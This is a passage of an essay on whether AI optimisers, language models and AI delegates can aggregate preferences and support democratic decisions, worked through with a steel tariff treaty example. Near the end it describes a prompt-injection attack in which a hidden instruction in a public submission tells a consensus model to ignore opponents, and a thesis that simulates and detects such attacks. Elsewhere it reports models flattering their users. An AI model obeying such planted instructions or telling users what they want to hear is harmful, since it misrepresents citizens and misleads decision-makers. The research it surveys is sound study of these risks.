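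Cycles are also impossible in some cases where no two people agree. Suppose everyone judges tariffs by how high they are, and likes a tariff less the further it is from their own ideal. The economist Duncan Black showed that with an odd number of voters, majority rule then always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's ideal at the top. The draft treaties differ in too many ways to fit on one scale. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's rankings closer to a common scale. This is a practical reason to let people talk before a machine counts their preferences.

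Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to give the rule more information. The theorem covers rules that use only the order in which people rank the options, so it does not apply to the tariff example, which uses the size of each gain and loss. But Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person prefers something is not enough by itself. The rule also has to compare one person's gain with another's, and Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense. He was probably too pessimistic, since nearly everyone would agree that $100 matters more to a laid-off worker than to a surgeon. But how much more is partly a judgment about values, so the members would be arguing about weights again.

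### People choose the ends, machines choose the means

Berlin thought that once people agreed on their ends, the remaining questions would be technical, "capable of being settled by experts or machines like arguments between engineers or doctors", but he did not expect people to agree. Sætra's defence of the magical decision box depends on a more modest version of this idea, in which people settle the ends through politics and leave the means to the machine.

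Voters may struggle to know what they want from a tariff before they have seen the choices. Ossa and Redding list popular claims that tariffs create jobs without raising prices, reduce imports and bring in revenue. These goals conflict because a tariff increases home production by raising the price producers can charge, and the more it reduces imports, the fewer are left to tax. Voters who endorsed every goal on the list would have given the machine nothing it could use. Similarly, all the treaty's members might agree to "give extra weight to threatened workers" and then disagree when they learn that a weight of 1.5 means free trade and a weight of 3 means a high tariff.

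The obvious solution is for the machine to calculate what a goal would lead to, and for ministers to change the goal and run it again if they dislike the result. This would be a very good way to use an optimiser, but ministers would then be judging the means as well, and working out their ends from the policies they could accept.

People also care about means for their own sake. Ossa and Redding explain that in a competitive market, a tax on consumption combined with a subsidy for home producers has the same effects on prices, quantities and welfare as a tariff. A machine that scored policies by those effects would rate the two equally. But a subsidy appears in the government's budget, which parliament can debate every year, while shoppers pay for a tariff without seeing it on the receipt. Someone who thinks people should know what they are paying for has a reason to prefer the subsidy.

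A government can also limit imports with a quota. If it auctions the import licences, it raises as much money as a tariff would. If it gives them to foreign firms, domestic prices are the same, but the money goes abroad. A machine instructed only to protect 10,000 jobs could choose either way of allocating the licences.

Engineers could add such concerns to the objective, for instance by subtracting points for hidden costs. But they would have to decide how many points to subtract and think of every objectionable method in advance. People often don't realise they object to a method until someone proposes it. The division between ends and means works much better for a job like assigning customs inspectors to ports, where few methods would bother anyone.

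### Showing the options without choosing

An optimiser can avoid weights by listing every efficient option without choosing among them. An option is efficient if no alternative would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. Free trade, the moderate tariff and the high tariff are all efficient. A policy with results of (1, −1, 2) is not, because the moderate tariff is better for both home groups and just as good for workers abroad. A machine can reject such a policy without weighing one group's interests against another's, which is valuable when ministers might otherwise adopt it by mistake.

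The list still depends on what the designers include. If they include free trade with compensation, the moderate tariff is no longer efficient. If they treat all home workers as one group, the machine might discard a policy that would have saved the ceramics industry. Ossa and Redding describe a trade agreement as efficient when no country can gain unless another loses. But they define a country's welfare as whatever its government is trying to achieve, which can include favours for lobbies, so an agreement that meets their definition could still be wasteful for citizens.

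With hundreds of tariffs, there would also be far too many efficient options to show ministers, so the designers would have to pick a dozen. They would therefore make some of the value choices before ministers made the final decision. This still seems the best of the technical answers, because the final decision remains visible and ministers can be made to defend it.

### Bargaining by formula

The members could instead ask the machine to find the deal that fair bargaining would produce. The mathematician John Nash published the best-known formula for this in 1950. For each option, the machine would multiply together the parties' gains compared with having no deal. It would then select the option with the highest product. A party that gains almost nothing pulls the product down, so the formula tends to spread the benefits. The parties' gains also don't have to be measured in a common unit.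 For example, measuring one party's gains in cents instead of dollars multiplies every product by 100, which leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

Suppose a trade war would follow if there were no deal, and home consumers would lose 4, home workers 6 and workers abroad 5. Compared with that outcome, the moderate tariff gives them gains of 6, 6 and 7, with a product of 252. Free trade gives gains of 10, 1 and 11, with a product of 110, and the high tariff has a product of 10. The moderate tariff therefore ranks first under the formula.

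If home workers would lose 20 in a trade war instead of 6, the product for free trade rises to 1,650, compared with 840 for the moderate tariff and 24 for the high tariff, so the formula selects free trade. Because a trade war would hurt them more, home workers get a worse deal, losing 5 instead of breaking even.

This is realistic, since desperate people do accept bad bargains, but it is a strange idea of fairness. The choice of fallback is a choice about values, and in practice powerful governments would largely make it. Ossa and Redding explain that a large country can use a tariff to push down the prices it pays foreign suppliers, as long as other countries do not retaliate, while a country too small to affect world prices only hurts itself. The large country can therefore threaten more believably to walk away. The treaty would also have to decide who counts as a party. If only governments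 bargain, steelworkers depend on a minister to look after their interests.

### Giving each moral theory a weight

Some philosophers who are unsure which moral theory is correct suggest weighting each one by how likely it is to be true. The treaty's members could weight the three objectives in the tariff example in the same way. With equal weights, the scores add up to −7 for free trade, 6 for the moderate tariff and 2 for the high tariff. The moderate tariff would also win a majority vote in which each objective had one vote, so here the method produces a plausible compromise.

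The answer is not always so clear. Suppose the members put a weight of 60% on the objective that counts only home residents, and 20% on each of the others. The high tariff now scores 4, the moderate tariff 2 and free trade −5. But the home-only objective has more influence than its 60% weight suggests, because its scores run from −9 to 9, partly because the formula triples the workers' numbers, while the scores for the worst-off group run only from −5 to 0. If we rescale each objective so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, the moderate tariff beats the high tariff by 0.71 to 0.64. The winner therefore depends on which scale the members use, and they cannot settle that choice by forecasting.

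Arrow's theorem may not be an obstacle here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that it does not apply when moral values take the place of voters. Unlike a voter, who can change their mind, a moral value can rank the same options in only one way, so a rule for combining rankings doesn't need to handle every possible combination.

Whoever sets the weights and the scales still makes the important choice. The method also works better for one person who is unsure than for a group that disagrees. A philosopher who is 60% sure of a theory can reasonably hedge. But if one government is certain that foreign workers count equally and another is certain that they don't, neither has any doubt for the weights to express.

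### Training AI to represent many viewpoints

A treaty body might put the question to a language model instead of an optimiser. Developers usually train these models with the help of annotators, who compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A separate program learns to predict these preferences, and the developers then train the model to produce answers that the program scores highly.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this training works like an election when annotators disagree. With unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the scores, it ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

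Suppose three of five annotators rank free trade first, the moderate tariff second and the high tariff third. The other two rank the moderate tariff first, the high tariff second and free trade third. Free trade beats each alternative with 60% of annotators, so its score is 60%. The moderate tariff beats free trade with 40% of them and the high tariff with all of them, which averages 70%. The training would therefore favour the moderate tariff, although most annotators rank free trade first. Without the high tariff among the answers, free trade would have won by 60% to 40%, so the result violates Arrow's independence condition.

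Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. A treaty's members might want exactly that, but they ought to know that they have chosen it. Before training, many developers replace the annotators' split opinions on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. This produces a different voting rule, which counts how many pairwise contests each answer wins. Free trade would win under that rule. Another training method matches a third rule, called maximal lotteries, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the training formula a "hidden ballot box". Developers also choose the voters, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on the judgments of an unrepresentative group of contractors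 does not learn society's preferences.

Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to preserve people's disagreements instead of averaging their views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works in and around this field and distinguishes three aims. Under Overton pluralism, a model sets out the range of views people hold. Under steerable pluralism, it reasons faithfully from a particular viewpoint on request. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in some population would. Asked about steel, a model might make the case for each tariff, argue as a car buyer would, or favour free trade in half its answers if half the public does.

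All of these could help people deliberate, but a treaty needs a single tariff rate for steel, which a list of opinions does not provide. As Wu and Bodhwani acknowledge, combining preferences can be useful when a system has to choose an action. The developers, or whoever instructs them, must also decide whose views the model should match. A model that matched the views of citizens in the treaty's member countries would leave out people elsewhere whose jobs depend on the tariff.

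It is also easy to misjudge whether a model represents people accurately. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example that can be applied to tariffs. Suppose 80% of people in steel towns want a tariff, as do 20% of people in equally large car towns. A model that swapped these figures would still correctly predict overall support of 50%. One method combines several models that each imitate a community, weighted by the community's share of the population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this method assumes each model represents its community well, which is difficult to test.

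Even a model that covers every view may not show all of them to any one user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. A steelworker and a car dealer could each ask about the tariff and come away reassured. The model's answers would look diverse to a researcher who collected them, but neither user would have heard a serious objection.

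Could several AI agents settle the disagreement by discussing it? *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents considered topics from twelve real citizens' assemblies. Two-thirds of the runs included a discussion. The agents filled in the same surveys as the human participants, giving their views on the issue and ranking the possible policies.

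The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as those in a European deliberative poll. But before any discussion, the agents' views were only about a third as far apart as those of the human participants. Flechtner also measured whether participants who thought alike about an issue came to rank the policies alike, a sign that they shared an understanding of what was at stake. Human groups improved on this measure by about 0.10 and AI groups by about 0.03, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The AI groups did best on a practical question about a bridge and got worse on contested questions such as Swiss healthcare reform and begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden.

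Flechtner then gave some agents distinct personas based on the views of real participants. This made their starting views more varied than those of the human groups, but discussion still did not improve their scores. That test included only 60 discussions, and the models in the main study dated from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. In the transcripts of the main study, the agents seldom defended incompatible positions and mostly added detail to views they already shared. If a treaty body asked such a group to settle the steel tariff, the agents could hardly disagree and still produce a polite, carefully reasoned compromise.

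## Could AI work out what people want without asking them to decide?

AI agents discussing the steel tariff among themselves would agree too easily, because their views start out so similar. The people who live under a tariff treaty disagree much more. The treaty body might want to take their views into account, but it could not hear everyone in person. If a billion citizens of the member countries each spoke for one minute, one after another, the hearing would last about 1,900 years.

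AI might work out what people want in several ways. A program could predict how each citizen would vote. It could act as a citizen's delegate, arguing and voting on their behalf. Or it could mediate by reading what people write and drafting a statement both sides can endorse.

### Predicting how people would vote

A voter who likes one party's trade policy and another's health policy usually has to vote for one party's whole platform. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, explore a proposal to give each citizen a software agent that could vote on policies one at a time. Such an agent is useful only if it can predict what its owner would choose, so they tested such predictions with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election.

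In an online experiment, 267 volunteers had chosen between random pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño and colleagues trained language models on half the volunteers' choices and personal details, such as age, education and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from their personal details alone. The four most accurate models were right between 69% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They usually did better than assuming that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's.

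The models were more accurate for left-leaning volunteers and for those with a college education. A treaty body that relied on them would therefore misjudge steelworkers' views more often than economists' views. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed some predictions.

Predictions were more useful for estimating the opinion of the whole group. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the proposals' overall popularity. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. The gain shrank as the sample grew, but it would be valuable in a country where pollsters can reach few people.

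*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model predicts people's answers much better when it knows more about each person. It used "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. Each twin had that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences and other topics. The researchers then asked both the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain news article.

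The twins scored 74.8% for accuracy, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Random answers scored 62.9%, and a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 74.6%. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but the correlation between their answers and the real ones was only about 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their average answer was only about as good a guide to public opinion as asking ten people.

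*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI proxies to vote for small investors, cites more encouraging research, in which personal information made predictions more accurate and less biased. The results differ partly because the studies tested predictions differently. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier study with much higher correlations compared each person's answers across many questions. A twin can do well on that test by giving the answers that are popular with everyone. To predict a vote on the steel tariff, it would have to model how a particular steelworker differs from a particular car dealer.

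### Sending a delegate

A delegate can take part in a discussion as well as vote. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe a public website where people can send AI agents to discuss questions for them. It works as follows:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of the user's views, called its memory.
2. At intervals that the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions. It joins any for which it judges its memory sufficient, and writes an opinion without consulting the user.
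3. Agents can propose statements for the whole group to adopt, and every agent ranks all the proposed statements.
4. The site combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements two at a time and can pick a winner even when the majorities form a cycle. (Arrow's theorem still applies to it.)
5. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the site then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows each user an action that may have misrepresented them.

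By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 without such an interview and 0.649 with one, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and visitors to the site may really have agreed with one another. But in one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words, and it is hard to believe that 36 people would have done the same.

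To delegate is to give someone power that you can limit, supervise and withdraw. Habermolt's users could supervise their agents, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but others probably never checked. Supervising an agent also takes more work as it becomes more useful, because correcting its memory does not correct the opinions it has already given.

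*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared delegates with other ways of taking part. In the study, 746 Americans considered how to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. On privacy, for example, they could put money towards limits on government surveillance or towards rules about consent. Each person tried three processes. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself.

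On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Sending an agent closed about half the gap between the single system and joining the discussion. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, it closed 68% of the gap. Participants rated the process about as fair when an agent represented them as when they spoke for themselves.

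But participants in the study didn't discuss anything with other people, so it can't show how delegates compare with an ordinary public meeting. When asked to imagine that comparison, participants were evenly split. Some disliked having an agreeable representative, and one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which the agents represented simulated people. The researchers randomly varied the instructions given to each agent and measured how close the final budget came to what its simulated client wanted. Agents had more influence if they spoke later, or if their clients told them to write long messages, be less cooperative or state preferences in numbers. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those built on Mistral Large the least.

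These results would worry the members of a trade treaty. A steel company could tell its agent to be talkative and stubborn, and pay for the most persuasive model. If everyone did the same, nobody would gain an advantage and the discussion would be worse. Organisers could limit this by giving every agent the same model and number of words, but they would then have to stop people from using a better agent to write their instructions.

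### Drafting a statement both sides can endorse

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Like DeepMind's earlier Democratic AI, it was trained to produce results people would approve of.

In a typical session, five people privately wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system combined these predicted rankings in a simulated election to select the best drafts. The people then ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the group also ranked. Each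 question took about fifteen minutes.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They trained one member of each group as the mediator and promised a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The advantage was modest, and the human mediators were not professionals. In other groups, participants chose the machine's revised statement over its first one between 64% and 68% of the time. Participants also agreed more with one another after using the machine, but not after exchanging opinions directly.

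Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success. After the round of criticism, the statements tended to give minorities more weight than their numbers warranted. The designers could increase or reduce that extra weight by changing the voting rule, which would be another choice about values, like the choice between total income and protection for the worst-off group.

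People may endorse a statement because it resolves their disagreement or because it avoids the subject. Steelworkers and car buyers could both accept that "trade should be open, with proper support for affected workers", and then resume their argument when someone proposed a 4% tariff. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suspect that some AI consensus statements win support by being vague. They also doubt that people would be so accommodating if the stakes were high, and think that a shortage of possible compromises is rarely the problem in politics.

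Some evidence supports their suspicion. Anthis and colleagues first asked groups of AI agents to write rules for swarms of AI agents. In 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed on a text at the first opportunity. When the researchers switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another, the agents began to disagree. A tariff is more like a budget, because a single rate has to apply to everyone.

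Low and colleagues tested whether there is a trade-off between representing a group and giving policymakers something they can use. They compared ten ways of writing a group statement in ten discussions, with two AI models as judges. The statements that won Habermolt's election were the most representative, but one judge scored them only 2.2 out of 5 for usefulness and the other 1.5. Statements from a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that agents do not recognise such specific statements as their own, but the judges disagreed sharply about how representative these statements were. One judge found the specific statement more representative than a plain summary in 26% of its clear verdicts, and the other did in 87%. The trade-off is plausible, but the judges disagree too much to establish how large it is.

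### Opinions that have not formed yet

Lazar and Manuali object that even if a program could perfectly predict everyone's present opinion of the steel tariff, it would still treat opinions as fixed. A car buyer who has never met a steelworker might favour free trade on Friday but, after a weekend of discussion, want the tariff to fall slowly instead. If the program counted Friday's opinion, the car buyer wouldn't get the chance to reconsider.

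In the budget study, participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 points when an agent took their place. Some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency, since few people would divide a budget the same way twice. Still, the 13.9-point change suggests that people can reconsider their views even when an agent does most of the talking.

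A more ambitious program might predict what people would think after a discussion. Flechtner's comparison of AI groups with citizens' assemblies gives reasons to doubt that current models could do this. The 407 human participants tended to move closer together as they talked, but the AI agents stayed as far apart as before or drifted slightly further apart. When Flechtner gave agents the varied views of real participants, discussion brought them closer on the underlying considerations but left their rankings of the policies almost unchanged, while rankings in the human groups had changed more. This second test was small, but a program that simulated an assembly in this way could easily predict the wrong outcome.

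Flechtner also cites a study that gave 54 language models the surveys from 24 citizens' assembly cases. It measured how closely each respondent's way of connecting values to policies matched that of the human participants. The models scored 0.18 on average and the humans 0.34. About half the models performed as well as people on average, but newer and more capable models were not consistently better.

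If a program correctly predicted that a weekend with car workers would persuade a steelworker to accept the tariff cut, the steelworker would still not have heard the reasons or met the people who gave them. Lazar and Manuali think that seeing a question from an opponent's point of view, and changing your mind because of it, is valuable in itself. Taking part in politics may also improve decisions, because opponents have a motive to dig up facts that the other side would rather hide, and people active in public life sometimes propose things that nobody had thought of. A program that predicts opinions from old data will not uncover hidden facts or propose new ideas.

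### A prediction is not a vote

Suppose your bank correctly predicts that you would lend a friend £100 if asked. The bank would still need your permission to transfer the money, because its prediction is only information about you. A vote likewise gives or withholds permission. A citizen can change their mind in the polling booth, stay at home in protest, or vote against ministers for behaving arrogantly, even if they like the ministers' tariffs. If a government counted predicted votes instead, citizens would lose the power to do these things, even if every prediction were right.

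Lazar and Manuali include this power among six values that democracy serves. Democracy gives citizens an equal say and lets them take part in political life and authorise those who govern them. It also helps people with conflicting interests live together, lets them change their minds through contact with one another, and pools what they know. Accurate predictions might help with pooling knowledge, but they do not authorise a government.

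The budget study hints that people care about more than accuracy. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them correctly, but differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for joining the discussion over sending an agent. Participants may have valued taking part for its own sake, or just enjoyed it more.

But people regularly authorise others to vote for them. Shareholders appoint proxies, and citizens elect members of parliament who often represent them badly. Lazar and Manuali accept that an AI delegate might follow its owner's preferences more faithfully than a politician does, and think the experiment is worth running. So the bank example is an argument against a government that predicts people's votes without their permission, but a much weaker one against a delegate that a citizen has chosen and instructed and can dismiss.

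Lazar and Manuali are doubtful even about such delegates. They point out that the delegates' votes still need a rule for combining them, and they see no reason why the losers should accept the result. This objection seems too strong, because if delegates vote openly and the majority wins, the count is as easy to check as in any election. Checking whether each delegate voted as its owner wanted is harder, because it depends on owners paying attention.

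### Would the losers accept it?

Losers' consent is the willingness of people on the losing side of a collective decision to accept it anyway. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it. They recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and priority for domestic workers over foreign ones.

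An AI first interviewed about half of the participants aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a map of other participants, positioned by how much a language model predicted each would support the proposal. Those who saw the map could click on a person and hear them describe, for example, losing a job. The others voted and saw the result without the map. The researchers arranged for every decision to go against the participant who saw it.

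Among people who had not given an interview, the map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw it trusted the decision more than about three-quarters of those who did not. The map also raised their understanding of how the decision came about by 0.77 standard deviations and their willingness to comply by 0.34, though the result for compliance is less certain. Their opinions on the policies barely changed, so the map seems to have helped people accept a decision that went against them without persuading them that they had been wrong.

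The interviews made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but among those interviewed, the map raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when they lost. A treaty body that interviewed millions of people and then decided against half of them might provoke the same reaction.

Whether participants supported or opposed the higher minimum wage, they saw a map on which most people disagreed with them. This is a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but it means that a persuasive display increased trust in a result the researchers had invented. A dishonest government could make itself appear more legitimate in the same way.

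The losers would therefore need a way to check the result. Anyone can recount published votes, but Lazar and Manuali point out that a language model that drafts a consensus may produce a different text on the next run, and that nobody can inspect the rule it followed. A lobbyist could also tamper with the result through prompt injection, by hiding an instruction in a public submission that tells the model to ignore everyone who opposes the steel tariff. In the thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks with opinions from a British deliberation experiment, to study how the attacks' success depends on their rhetoric and the balance of opinion. The thesis also explores defences, including software that detects the hidden instructions.

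### What to automate

In the United States, patients, doctors and officials spent about twenty years revising the formula for allocating donated kidneys. The old formula was based on time on the waiting list and how many years of life a transplant would add. Many people thought this was unfair to the elderly or to patients in urgent need. The new formula, developed through many rounds of public consultation, weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues use this example to show what public deliberation can achieve and how slowly it works. It is also encouraging for the tariff case, because it shows that ordinary people can argue productively about an objective function.

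*Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI could make this kind of deliberation possible for far more people. Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members. Public hearings favour people with free time and confidence, and tend to exclude shift workers, working parents and people who do not speak the language well. AI can translate, explain technical terms, summarise thousands of comments and help people express their views. Each extra participant adds little cost beyond the computing. In a consultation on a treaty, a coffee farmer in Ethiopia could question a steelworker in Ohio, and both could ask what the forecast means for their own towns.

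This is a strong argument against keeping AI out of deliberation altogether, since most of the world's people usually have no other chance to deliberate. But it supports using AI to help people deliberate, and Enríquez and colleagues explicitly reject using machines to judge on people's behalf. They also warn that language models favour Western values and tend to flatter their users.

Lazar and Manuali make a similar distinction. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions, such as votes and the procedures that settle them. They are more hopeful about using them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. Even there, they have reservations about summaries, which can change the meaning of a comment or overlook a rare but important one. If one town objected that a tariff cut would close its only employer, a summary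 of a million submissions could omit the objection.

Flechtner is concerned with whether people use the AI's output in their own reasoning or treat it as reasoning already done for them. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog about the Habermas Machine, likewise argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. In the tariff case, small design changes can determine whether the AI supports people's judgement or replaces it.

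| Task | Supports people's judgement | Replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting opinions | Ministers use the predictions to decide whom to consult | The treaty body counts the predictions as votes |
| Acting as a delegate | The agent explains a proposal and suggests a vote, which its owner casts | The agent votes unless its owner objects |
| Mediating | People amend the draft and vote on it | The draft takes effect because the system predicts that people would accept it |

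The Habermas Machine predicts votes, but it belongs in the middle column because participants then rank the drafts themselves, so a bad prediction wastes only a few minutes of their time. A delegate that votes unless its owner objects is much riskier, because its votes stand by default, like the rates set by a tariff machine that ministers can override. If citizens in the treaty case checked their delegates as rarely as Habermolt's users did, nearly every mistaken vote would count.

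## What do elected representatives do that a machine could not?

Members of parliament do much more than vote, so replacing them with a software delegate that nobody checks could be a loss, even though few voters follow their work from week to week. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin observed that earlier writers had often defined representation by how it starts or how it ends. It starts when people authorise someone to act for them, usually in an election. It ends when that person answers for what they did, and voters keep or remove them. Neither definition covers what the representative does in between.

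In between, Pitkin thought, representatives have to act in people's interests and respond to what they want. They may go against their constituents' wishes, but then they owe them a good explanation. The constituents must also be capable of judging for themselves. Someone who looks after people the way a guardian looks after a small child does not represent them in this sense, and neither would a machine that raised everyone's income without listening to anyone.

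Edmund Burke, an eighteenth-century politician and writer, gave the best-known account of a representative's judgement. In 1774 he told the Bristol voters who had just elected him that he owed them his judgement as well as his hard work, and that he would betray them if he gave it up to suit their opinions. Four years later he supported freer trade with Ireland, which Bristol's merchants opposed because they feared Irish competition. Burke defended his position in published letters and did not change it. Partly because of this dispute, he faced defeat in the 1780 election and withdrew, and a patron found him another seat.

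In those six years, Burke did most of what we expect of a representative. Voters authorised him, and he spoke for them, bargained with other members and used his own judgement. He then answered to them for his decisions and lost his seat.

### The trouble with politicians

Many politicians do this work badly. Members of Congress used to set American tariffs themselves. *The New Political Economy of U.S. Trade* (Frieden and Lake, 2026) describes how, after the Civil War, each member voted for tariffs that protected other members' industries in return for protection for their own.

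Suppose a tariff earns one of three districts 10 but costs every district 4 in higher prices. If two representatives trade votes to pass both their tariffs, each of their districts gains 10, pays 8 and comes out 2 ahead, while the third district loses 8. If the third representative makes similar deals and all three tariffs pass, every district gains 10, pays 12 and ends up 2 worse off than with no tariffs.

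In 1930, Congress began a limited revision of tariffs to help farmers. As the Depression set in, nearly every industry demanded protection, and the resulting Smoot-Hawley Tariff set some of the highest rates in American history. Canada, Britain, France and others retaliated, and the value of world trade fell by about two-thirds. Frieden and Lake add that trade would have fallen in the Depression anyway, and that economists disagree about how much harm the tariff did.

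Politicians also have short time horizons. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *A Central Banker's Plea for Less Power* (Fox, 2018) that even knowledgeable and committed politicians need to deliver something for voters in the short run. A tariff that saves a mill before the next election may therefore appeal to them even if it makes the country poorer ten years later.

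It is also unclear how much ordinary voters influence their representatives. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared American policy with public opinion on 1,779 proposed changes between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect on whether a change happened.

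Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of these proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a much smaller gap than the original result suggests. Gilens and Page had already acknowledged the overlap, but argued that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no real influence. This is hard to settle because researchers have few cases of disagreement from which to tell which group politicians listen to.

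A machine whose formula counted everyone equally would avoid this problem if everyone also had an equal say in choosing the formula. But lobbyists who now write to members of Congress would write to the formula's designers instead. In *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, a review of research on AI and representation, Rymon (2025) notes that political groups come to fight over the power to design such systems.

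### From lotteries to Landru

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace elections with lotteries. Guerrero is mainly worried about capture, in which powerful groups get politicians to serve them at everyone else's expense. Capture is easier because voters cannot follow every complicated issue. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) describes a proposal in which about 300 randomly chosen people would make the laws in a single area, such as farming or tax. They would hear from experts and serve for three years, with a third of them leaving each year. Bribing one of them would be a poor investment, since each would have little power and soon leave.

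The philosopher Lachlan Umbers doubts that this would end capture. Rich groups could pay for favourable research by the experts who advise the lawmakers, and inexperienced lawmakers might be easier to mislead than politicians.

Slater sets this dispute aside and asks what follows if Guerrero is right. Guerrero favours lotteries because they would respond better to what the public wants and produce better policies. But if those two things are all that matter, a sufficiently good AI would be better still. Slater imagines one called Landru, after a computer that rules a planet in *Star Trek*. It draws on surveys and social media, gives everyone's views equal weight and can change a policy at once when opinion shifts. Politicians start to copy its proposals. When one politician ignores its advice and things go badly, the public votes in a referendum to let Landru decide everything.

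Slater thinks such a society would lack authorisation. Suppose your assistant orders new furniture without asking. You could reasonably feel wronged, even if you would have ordered the same furniture. If you had told the assistant to make all such decisions, you would have no grounds for complaint, but you still would not have chosen the furniture yourself. Slater argues that a society, like a person, is autonomous only if it is responsible for how its life goes. To be responsible in this way, he argues, it must keep making important decisions.

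The public would therefore need to vote regularly, not just in one referendum, and to know roughly what it was voting for and why the machine chose one policy over another. Slater doesn't say how often people should vote, and the argument needs some answer. It should also explain why, if a vote on Landru every fifty years is too rare, a vote every five years is enough for a parliament that passes hundreds of laws most voters never hear about. Part of the reason is that voters can still put pressure on a parliament between elections, whereas Landru treats their complaints as more data.

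The example of the assistant also shows the limits of Slater's argument, since a busy employer might be delighted never to think about furniture again. The argument works best for decisions that shape a country's life, such as whether its farming villages survive, and hardly applies to minor ones such as the duty on umbrellas.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman reaches a similar point by ruling out other objections. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything people have digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. If it were reliable, people who value democracy only for its results would have to support it, and those who value democracy for preventing social hierarchy might have no objection. The remaining argument is that people would feel alienated from a world they had no part in making. Lechterman is unsure how much this matters, and suspects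 many people would accept some alienation if the algocrat greatly reduced injustice.

So people could authorise a tariff machine in a way that meets Slater's conditions. Voters in each member country could choose between parties that favoured different formulas, see what each formula would do to steel towns and food prices, and change their minds at the next election. But this would still require parties and politicians.

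### Speaking, judging and bargaining

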